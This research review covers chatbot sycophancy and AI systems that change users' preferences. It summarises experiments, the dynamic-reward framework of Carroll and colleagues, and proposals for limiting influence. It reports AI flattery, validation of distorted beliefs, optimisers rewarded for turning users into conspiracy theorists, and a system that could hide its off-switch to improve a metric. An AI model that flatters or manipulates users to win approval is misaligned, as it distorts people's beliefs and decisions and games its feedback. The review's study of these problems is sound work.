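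Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned toward an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and a professor's endorsement moved them more than an unreliable person's. But they mostly kept their answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training gave in to such objections more often than the model it came from.

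The two studies show that a developer who stopped training on user approval would still have a sycophantic model. They don't show that training on approval is harmless, because neither repeatedly retrained a chatbot on ratings of its own conversations, as Williams and colleagues did.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Meta, analysed three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. Where two replies differed in how far they agreed with the user, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. Often they were right to, because the user's claim was correct. On moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, the more agreeable reply led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer,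 but trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

A preference of 59% is weak, but it can increase a chatbot's approval in every conversation if the chatbot can make any reply a little more agreeable. The difference between datasets also suggests that developers could reduce the incentive to be agreeable by choosing carefully whom they ask for feedback and how they ask.

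Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily remove inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grades from a language model instructed to look for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the instructions downplayed those qualities. The researchers had searched for qualities likely to increase it, so most instructions would probably have a smaller effect.

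Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before their question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A chatbot that remembers its users therefore has more to agree with, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot used the same kind of background information to pick out its targets.

### Feeling in the right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how sycophancy affects people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, though participants didn't know this. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their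 own lives with a flattering or a disapproving chatbot.

After the real conversations, people who had talked with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after flattery.

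Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot that gave them more, and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by user ratings would release the one that left people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. Every group received advice, so the results can't show how much flattery alone affected people.

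*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing them to accept wrong answers, the ordinary chatbot was 60% accurate and the objective version 82%. About 400 people then each used one of several versions to discuss policies or get feedback on their emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying, but versions instructed to flatter got no better ratings than the ordinary one. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions.

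### When agreement hardens a view

Sycophancy becomes a preference shift when people take the agreement as evidence. Suppose someone is 60% sure that they were right in a quarrel. They expect an honest adviser to agree with them 80% of the time if they were right and 40% of the time if they were wrong. If a chatbot agrees, their confidence should rise to:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4} = 0.75$$

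If the user asks again and treats the next agreement as new evidence, their confidence rises to 86%. But a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed whether or not the user was right, so its agreement is not evidence, and someone who knew this would stay at 60%.

Suppose the chatbot's stated position is that the user was entirely right, or 100 on this scale. The chatbot sided with the user first, and the user then moved further that way, from 60 to 86. An agreement score based on the user's latest answer would count all 26 points as a gain.

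Such shifts may not show up in an average. If a chatbot makes one user surer that they should apologise and another surer that they shouldn't, the average willingness to apologise can stay the same. To detect this, researchers have to check whether people who began on opposite sides end up further apart.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied how chatbots influenced 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much money to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked with an ordinary chatbot, an especially sycophantic one, or none. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they talked with it than when they decided alone. Most of the 249 researchers asked to predict the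 results expected the reverse.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people still ended up no further apart than those without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that participants learned something from the arguments and, on average, allowed for the usual amount of flattery, like the person above who stays at 60%. Consistent with this explanation, people who seldom used AI converged less.

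These results can be reconciled with those of Cheng and colleagues. In both cases, people stayed closer to their own side with a more sycophantic chatbot than with a less sycophantic one. Only Conlon and Schwardmann compared the chatbots with no chatbot, and in that comparison the information in the replies outweighed the flattery. Their tasks were also less personal than a quarrel with a friend.

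Other evidence is mixed. According to Naveed and Fain, an experiment by Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann note that only models the researchers had made more sycophantic or more challenging had this effect, and that standard models did not. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes.

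*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to study 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Where the risk was moderate or severe, Claude most often created it by validating what the user said. Most of these users built on the belief Claude had validated, and the conversations tended to escalate.

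In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting people's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-ups than usual. Developers should worry about this pattern, but the study was observational. People who already held a strange belief may have sought out agreement and enjoyed it, without Claude changing their minds.

### Changing what people approve of

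People could also come to want more flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title over time, mainly in comparison with a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. If friends become less satisfying, a chatbot that always agrees gains an advantage without improving. But people could become less satisfied with others and still rate chatbots by the same standard.

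Research has not yet shown that training a chatbot on user approval leads it to change real people. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned from approval to change what users did, but the users were simulated. Cheng and colleagues changed real people's judgements, but they had set up their chatbot to flatter. Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on real users' heart reactions, but they measured only those reactions and the chatbot's replies.

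Asking for ratings later would help with some harms. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. A rating given the next day would reflect that regret. Later ratings would not help in about 50 other cases, in which people had adopted distorted beliefs and mostly still held them. A late rating, like any objective that relies on a person's final preferences, depends on the judgment of someone whom the system may already have changed.

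A company could test whether its chatbot changes what people approve of. It would first ask new users to rate a set of replies, some frank and some flattering, and then give a random half of them a less flattering version of the chatbot. Six months later, it would ask everyone to rate a similar set. If ratings for the flattering replies had risen more among users of the ordinary chatbot, the company would know that this chatbot had gained some of its approval by changing what its users approve of.

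## Eight answers to whose preferences count

Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. The assistant must go against one of these requests. It could have avoided the conflict by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer minded what she ate, and she would then have given it an excellent rating.

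In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask what an assistant should maximise when people's preferences change and the assistant can cause the change. They assume the assistant knows how a person would rate every action, both now and after any possible change. Even so, each of the eight objectives they compare fails in at least one simple example, so better surveys alone would not solve the problem.

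### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system picks an action, the action leads to a new state, and a fixed reward function gives the step a number. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a whole family, one for each "cognitive state" a person can be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's ratings, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

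$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of world states, Θ the set of cognitive states and *A* the set of actions. *T* gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. *R* with the subscript θ is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step, so the same person can rate the same step differently in different cognitive states.

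In the main example, a system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing for a step, he goes back to how he was. His ratings are:

| | System does nothing | System shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

No policy is best in both rows, because present-day Bob never wants to be shown the content, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it.

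Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing each policy with one that never acts. A policy influences a person if it makes their cognitive state develop differently than it would under the inactive policy. An objective creates an influence incentive if all of the best policies under it, not just some, influence the person.

This definition includes side effects. Suppose a system is rewarded for acting as randomly as possible, and its random actions change people's minds. Its objective has an influence incentive under this definition, even though the system gains nothing from changing anyone's mind and a causal diagram would show no path from people's opinions to the reward.

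Most of the eight objectives add up ratings over *H* steps, where *H* is the horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

They differ mainly in which version of the person, θ, does the rating:

| Objective | What the system maximises |
|---|---|
| Real-time | The sum of ratings, each from the person as they are at that step |
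| Final | The sum of ratings from the person as they are at the end |
| Initial | The sum of ratings from the person as they were at the start |
| Natural-shift | The sum of ratings, each from the person as they would have been at that step if the system had done nothing |
| Constrained real-time | The real-time sum, but only among policies that don't influence the person |
| Myopic | The person's present rating of the next action alone |
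| Privileged | The sum of ratings from one version of the person that the developer picks |
| Unambiguously desirable | No single sum: every possible version must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing |

### Judging by the person as they are now

The case for the real-time objective is that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. If the system does nothing for *H* steps, Bob's ratings add up to 10*H*. If it shows him the content at every step, he rates the first step −100 and each of the others +100:

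$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0. Influencing Bob scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten, by 800 to 100. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

To protect himself over ten steps, Bob would have to rate the content below −800, and over a hundred steps, below −8,900. Perhaps −100 is too mild for someone who really hates the idea, but if Bob could adjust his ratings like this, so could the conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two would then keep making their ratings more extreme forever to outweigh each other's.

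The real-time objective can even favour influence that no version of the person wants. In another of their examples, a person initially rates doing nothing 5 and influence 0. After being influenced, the person rates doing nothing 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer that the system do nothing, which would earn 50 over ten steps. But influencing the person at every step except the last earns 0, then 20 eight times, then 25, for a total of 185. The system scores higher because the influenced person rates both actions higher. Adding the two versions' ratings together assumes that a 20 from one is worth four times a 5 from the other, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

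### Judging by the person at the end

The final objective is motivated by the idea that people often understand their wants better in hindsight. It gives the system even more freedom to influence people than the real-time objective does. If the system shows Bob the content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and, looking back, rates even the first step +100. Influencing him therefore scores higher than not influencing him, 100 to 10, even with a horizon of a single step.

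Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, because annotators judge a reply only after it has affected them.

### Initial preferences and lock-in

The idea behind the initial objective is that a system should have no reason to change a person if the objective ignores every such change. This works for Bob if the system learns his preferences before he has seen any conspiracy content.

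If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him the content. If he happens to lose interest, the best policy is to win him back, whatever he now says. This is called lock-in, because the system keeps a person's preferences as they were when they were measured. Asking Bob again periodically may not help, because once he is locked in, he will say that he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

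The opposite can happen too. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. The best policy by his initial preferences is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever, although by then he rates each step −10. The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he wanted at first.

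Parfit discussed two theories of how a rational person should treat desires at different times. As Carroll and colleagues summarise them, the present-aim theory is that people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to their later aims. The self-interest theory is that they should do what is best for them in the long run, even against their present desires. The young Derek should write poems under the first theory, but probably not under the second if his happiness is what matters. The initial objective resembles the present-aim theory, except that "now" stays fixed at the day of the survey. Parfit also considered whether people could judge their lives as a whole, from no particular point in time. He concluded that this is impossible in practice, because people always judge from some moment in their lives.

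One way to reduce lock-in is to keep updating the preferences the system uses. *static vs dynamic alignment*, a forum post, argues that AI systems should follow what people want now, but that training is more likely to fix them on what people wanted at the time of training. Carroll and colleagues develop a version in which the system replans at every step, using the person's preferences at that step. This system leaves present-day Bob alone, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had already become one. It also pushes Derek into poetry, though it stops encouraging him once he is unhappy.

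### Preferences as they would have been

The natural-shift objective allows for changes in a person's preferences that would have happened anyway, as does one of the three scores in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation. When it is uncertain how the person would have changed, the objective weights each possible version of them by its probability.

The natural-shift objective also fails in the poet example. Without the assistant, Derek would have stayed ambitious and never tried poetry, so the system keeps using the preferences of a Derek who still longs to be a poet, even though the real Derek is miserable. The objective also rules out some kinds of help. If a good teacher gives a student a taste for mathematics that the student would never have acquired alone, the teacher gets no credit for the student's enjoyment of it.

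A stricter option is to forbid influence altogether. The constrained real-time objective allows only policies under which the person's cognitive state develops just as it would have anyway, and the best of these is the one with the highest real-time ratings. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also stops an AI personal trainer from doing its job with Diana. She is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and the trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once she has worked out, she rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she is tired. Since a nudge changes her ratings, the constraint forbids it. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

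### Long horizons

Bob's case is an instance of a more general theorem, proved by Carroll and colleagues. The theorem covers a person with two possible reward functions and an action that permanently switches the person from the first to the second, in a setting with finitely many states where nothing happens at random. If some policy can achieve a higher long-run average of the person's real-time ratings per step after the switch than any policy can without it, then every best policy under the real-time objective makes the switch once the horizon is long enough.

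The reason is that the losses from influencing someone happen once, while the gains keep coming. If influence costs *C* points in total and then gains *g* points per step, it pays when:

$$H > \frac{C}{g}$$

With Bob's numbers, *C* is 200 and *g* is 90, so influence produces a net gain within three steps. If *g* were only 0.1 points per step, it would produce a net gain after 2,000 steps. A feed that shows someone a hundred posts a day would reach that number in under three weeks.

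The theorem makes fairly few assumptions, but one is that the changed person can be more satisfied. It also assumes that every step counts equally, whereas many training methods give later rewards less weight. With Bob's numbers and an unlimited horizon, influence would not raise the total reward if each step counted for less than 55% as much as the one before. The theorem describes the best policy, and training may never find that policy.

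### Why short horizons don't solve it

If long horizons reward influence, a developer could instead use the myopic objective, which trains the system to look only one step ahead. Such a system does not influence present-day Bob, because he rates the content −100 and the system ignores the +100 that would follow. The myopic objective also rules out any influence that takes several steps.

A myopic system can fail by serving clickbait. In the paper's example, users rate a misleading headline higher than real news at first, but it makes them disillusioned with the recommendations, and their later ratings fall. The myopic system ignores that fall and serves the clickbait. A system with a longer horizon serves news, except perhaps at the last step. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

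A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may end up rewarding slower influence instead, such as encouraging addiction. The same kind of influence can also be optimal at some horizons and not at others. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the points per step eventually falling below zero. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

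It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube chose recommendations one at a time, but it scored each by how much watching it was expected to lead to in the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly releasing such a system, collecting the results and retraining it amounts to a standard algorithm for long-horizon reinforcement learning. With accurate enough predictions, this process would arrive at the long-horizon policy. They add that real platforms are messier, so this may happen only in part.

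Krueger and colleagues had found a related problem in 2020. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would pick it up with enough training. Myopic training is supposed to hide the incentive to change people, since any benefit from changing them arrives later. Their second toy test, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move, helps explain how this can fail:

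| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point next time. A program that maximizes only the present reward should therefore always defect. Q-learning sometimes cooperated instead. Because it usually repeats its last move, its rewards mostly come from cooperating after it has cooperated, worth 0, and defecting after it has defected, worth −0.5. Cooperation then looks at least as good as defection, even though the algorithm gives no weight to future rewards.

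Krueger and colleagues also tried copying the best performers in their simulated news recommender. The recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed earlier and further. When they compared recommenders of equal accuracy, copying led to more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. A developer who tested for the problem on a weak system could therefore miss it.

The mix of users changed too, usually until only one type of user was left. This can raise an agreement score without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of a service's users agree with it on nine questions out of ten, and the other half agree on three. The average is six. If the users who agree less leave, the average rises to nine.

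### Choosing the right self

Each objective so far follows a fixed rule about time. The privileged objective instead lets the developer decide which version of a person is the right judge. The developer could choose a version that exists or an ideal one, such as the person with more knowledge and clearer thinking. If the developer chooses well, the system behaves well, but the mathematics doesn't help with the choice.

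Diana and Bob have the same four ratings, and their cognitive states change in the same way. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone. A rule based only on the numbers can't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues note that even Diana's case is open to argument, because she may have every right to spend the evening on the couch.

Real data can be just as ambiguous. *Moral Change or Noise? (2025)* tracks people's answers to moral questions over several sessions. In two groups, the answers became more predictable and depended on fewer features of each scenario. A developer should prefer the earlier answers if people had stopped considering all the information, but the later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. The paper concludes that developers need to understand why preferences change before deciding which ones to use.

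A developer could also take a weighted average of the different selves' preferences, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes for human decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward, but question whether there is a clear way to set the weights. If the person sets new weights at each decision, even reasonable choices can produce plans that contradict each other.

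### Approval from every possible self

The last objective avoids choosing between selves by requiring all of them to approve. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{do nothing}})$$

Here *EU* is the total rating this version of the person would expect to give the policy. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the others. Carroll and colleagues call this combination ParetoUD.

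This answer works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. No version of Taylor would rather the AI system did nothing, so it may encourage either career, even though doing so influences Taylor a great deal.

For Bob and Diana, the test rules out every policy except doing nothing. Each time the system shows the content, present-day Bob's total falls by 110 points compared with doing nothing, so he vetoes every policy that ever shows it. Tired Diana likewise vetoes every nudge. It doesn't matter how much the other version would gain, because the test doesn't weigh one version's gain against another's loss.

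The veto also belongs to people who may never exist, namely those an AI system could turn a user into. A system that can change people in more ways therefore faces more vetoes. Suppose a user would benefit from reminders to take a medicine, but the system could turn the user into someone who hates reminders. The test may then forbid the reminders, even if the system would never make that change.

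### Which objective does a score resemble?

Carroll and colleagues match several common training methods to their objectives. The same reasoning extends to other agreement scores:

| Agreement score | Closest objective |
|---|---|
| A feed's clicks over a long period | Real-time |
| A feed's next click | Myopic |
| A thumbs-up for each reply, with training that looks ahead over the whole conversation | Real-time |
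| A thumbs-up for one reply, with no looking ahead | Myopic |
| A rating or opinion survey after the conversation | Final |
| The shopping score with the customer's first goal and weight | Initial |
| A comparison with similar people who never saw the system's output | Natural-shift |
| Li and Song's budget for changing the human | Constrained real-time, loosely, since it allows some change |
| A comparison with an independent answer key | Privileged |

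The matches are approximate. For example, a thumbs-up for one reply is also a final rating if reading the reply can change the reader's mind. The matches also assume that the system has enough information to tell which cognitive state a person is in, and that people in the same state change in the same way. Where these assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the ratings of different people and different versions of them. The system then follows a privileged self that nobody chose and that may not correspond to any real person.

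None of these scores resembles ParetoUD. To use ParetoUD, a developer would need ratings from every version of a person that the system could create, including versions it should never create.

### Is doing nothing the only safe answer?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive objective for an AI system serving people whose preferences change. Developers can be cautious and build systems that help only where all of a person's selves, past and future, would agree, but those systems may do very little. Or developers can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and children through changes in what they want without a theory of how to do it.

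Kanwal and Tran build on this framework but think ParetoUD makes alignment trivial. They argue that doing nothing always passes its first test, so in practice ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They are right about Bob and Diana, but their reasoning is incomplete because the second test rules out doing nothing whenever another policy is better for one self and no worse for the others, as in Taylor's case. ParetoUD recommends doing nothing only when the selves disagree too much for such a policy to exist. How often real people's possible selves disagree that much is an open question that can't be settled with simple examples.

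They also object that the framework doesn't distinguish passing moods from lasting commitments. Diana's wish to stay on the couch is a passing mood and her wish to be fit may be a lasting commitment, but the framework treats both as inputs to a rating. A developer who could distinguish the two kinds of wish would have a reason to treat Diana differently from Bob.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. Their reward functions let people rate what the system does, so people can express a view about its influence on them only indirectly. Bob can give the conspiracy content −100, but he can't say that he would accept becoming a conspiracy theorist if persuaded by good evidence and not if worn down by a feed. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate the change itself, and Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change someone.

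## Judging how a preference changed

Kanwal and Tran assume that any AI system people use for a long time will change what they want. Their proposal, constructive alignment, therefore allows such changes but limits how a system may cause them. The system tries to maximise the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and it may use only policies that satisfy five constraints.

In the formulas, θₜ stands for everything the person prefers at step *t*, from passing wants to broad values. A trajectory τ is the whole record, up to the last step *T*, of what happened in the world, what the person wanted and believed, what the system did, and how it presented the options.

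### Five limits on influence

Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's different layers of preference:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

*D* measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do in situation *s*. The discount γ, which is at most 1, can make later conflict count for less. ε is the total conflict allowed.

Reflective endorsement limits regret:

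$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back from the end. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened.

Bounded influence limits how far the system moves someone away from a baseline:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

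Δ is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. The budget *B* limits the sum of these distances over all steps, and δ limits the distance at any one step. This budget compares people with how they would have developed under π₀, whereas Li and Song's compared them with how they behaved at first.

Epistemic integrity requires that the system not let the factual beliefs on which preferences depend become less accurate, on average, from one step to the next. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' mistaken theories about learning can shape what they want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes what they want. The constraint covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements.

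Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less sure the system is of what a person wants, the more it should favour actions that keep the person's options open. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this constraint.

### Could a manipulator satisfy them?

Coherence is itself a kind of agreement score between the layers of one person's preferences. Suppose the late-night shopper's urges would lead to buying clearance goods 90% of the time, while the shopper's commitment to saving would allow it 10% of the time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one measure of disagreement that Kanwal and Tran suggest, is then about 0.37. It falls to 0 if the app helps the shopper resist, so that the urges also lead to a purchase only 10% of the time, or if the shopper abandons the commitment and happily buys 90% of the time.

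Kanwal and Tran write about bringing people's goals back into line with their deeper commitments, but the formula doesn't require the goals to change rather than the commitments. The formula also counts conflict that the person had before meeting the system. Someone agonising over whether to leave their church could exceed the limit without any outside influence, and the system would then have an incentive to hurry them toward a decision. Counting only the conflict that the system adds would remove this problem.

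Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective, because a successful manipulator controls the person's final judgement. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of the feed that converted him. The constraint does stop influence that people come to regret, such as pushing Derek into poetry. But the system can make a failing policy pass by changing the person until they no longer regret it. Kanwal and Tran mention that a developer could instead require endorsement over a longer window. That would help with Bob only if the window included a time before the feed converted him.

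The other constraints therefore have to provide most of the protection. Epistemic integrity protects Bob if someone can establish that the conspiracy content is false. It doesn't protect the shopper, who may know all the prices and be tired of resisting. Keeping options open might help the shopper, but the system only has to do this when it is unsure what the person wants. A shopper who has given up and buys everything the app suggests is very easy to predict, so the protection weakens when it is most needed. A developer could fix this by requiring the system to keep people's options open however confident it is.

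Suppose an AI tutor raises a student's interest in mathematics by 5 points per lesson, on a scale from 0 to 100, for eight lessons, and a feed raises a user's distrust of vaccines by 5 points per session for eight sessions. If the baseline is no contact at all, the distances from it in both cases are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, which add up to 180, so any influence budget that blocks the feed also blocks the tutor.

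Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor. If a human tutor would have raised the student's interest by 4 points per lesson, the distances run from 1 to 8 and add up to 36. A budget of 100 then allows the tutor and still blocks the feed. But the feed's distances would also add up to 36 if its owner chose as the baseline a partisan television channel that raises distrust by 4 points per session. The budget therefore separates teaching from propaganda only if whoever chose the baselines had already made that distinction.

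Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's current path involves addiction or violence, because helping that person means moving them off that path.

The formula has two more weaknesses that a developer could repair. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but Δ measures how far a person is from the baseline. With a limit of 10 points, the system could move someone 9 points in one evening but could not move them 1 point a week for eleven weeks. Limiting how much Δ grows at each step would control speed. Δ also compares averages, so it could be zero for a system that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes.

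Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure the distances, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they say each choice involves moral commitments. They also propose stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a pocket translator would need less scrutiny than a companion chatbot.

### Three people who come to love jazz

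The constraints mostly compare states of a person by whether the person is conflicted, regretful, or far from the baseline. A more direct approach is to ask how the person got from one state to the other. Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

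Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. A recommender system serves Finley, who has no view on jazz, a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. A jazz station that scored itself by how many people shared its taste would count all three as the same gain.

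Most people would accept what happened to Daniel and object to what happened to Elsa, whatever they think of jazz. Ammann attributes the difference to how much the person directed the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped listening at any time, while the cult's methods were designed to take that ability away from Elsa. Finley's case is in between. Finley didn't seek out jazz, and the recommender served its owner's commercial interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. But Finley could close the app far more easily than Elsa could leave the cult.

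Ammann uses "legitimate" roughly as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government came to power properly, a separate question from whether its policies are good. Legitimacy in this sense can come in degrees.

The duty not to prevent legitimate change matters for any score that holds a system to a person's first answers. Ammann borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that putting a number on what we value narrows our attention to what the number measures. A student who watches only their grades may stop noticing whether they are still curious. Similarly, an assistant that chooses new hobbies for someone from a questionnaire will tend to leave out whatever the questionnaire didn't cover. The person may then never get the chance to change as Daniel did.

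### Checking for legitimacy

Ammann offers the criteria as a starting point, not a measuring instrument. But a legitimate change should at least leave a person able to judge the influence, refuse it and revise the result, and researchers could test each of these. Some of the earlier experiments come close:

| The person's ability | A possible test | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To judge the influence | Tell a random half of users which way the system leans, and see whether they move less | Most users of biased writing assistants noticed no bias, and warnings did not reduce the shift |
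| To refuse it | Give a random half an easy way to switch it off, and see whether the shift stops | On X, people who switched the algorithm off had not measurably changed their opinions back after seven weeks |
| To revise the result | Show people the best case for their old view, and see whether they still respond to it | After a chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation that corrected its claims left people believing the theory less than at the start |

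The biased writing assistants do worst on these tests. The conspiracy chatbot does better on revision than one might expect, although its users needed someone to give them the correction.

None of the tests is conclusive. A person who keeps a new opinion after hearing the other side may have lost the ability to reconsider, or may have reconsidered and found the new opinion better. Asking people whether they felt free doesn't settle the question either, because the people to whom the chatbot promoted conspiracies rated it as more collaborative. Training a system on any of these measures would also reward it for looking legitimate. For example, a system scored on how few people switch it off could improve its score by hiding the switch.

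The criteria can also be too strict. Nobody can stop halfway through becoming a parent, and few people can foresee how it will change them, but we don't usually call the change illegitimate. Ammann accepts that the standard would rule out some good outcomes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful if people had no say in the change and no way to undo it, but it would also protect people from changes that look good only to whoever is pressing the button.

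### Does this bring value judgements back?

An agreement score seems attractively neutral because it only counts matches. Judging whether a preference changed legitimately requires deciding how much freedom and information the person needed, which depends on a view about how people ought to form their preferences. Parents, churches and advertisers have very different views on this.

But the score was never neutral, because someone has to choose whose answers count and from what point in time, and the best policy for Bob depended on that choice. Judging the process also requires less agreement than judging the result. A jazz lover and someone who hates jazz may never agree on whether Elsa's new taste is an improvement, but they can agree that the cult wronged her.

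This reply works well for Elsa and less well for Finley. How much a feed may push its users is itself a question about process, and when people disagree about it, someone will have to choose a standard. People could at least criticize that standard, whereas the choice of survey dates can settle the same question without anyone noticing.

### Answers that change without any influence

Judging how a preference changed requires knowing that it did, and *Moral Change or Noise?* shows how difficult that is. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as their number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and any past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and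 the researchers shuffled the order and layout so that people wouldn't recognise them.

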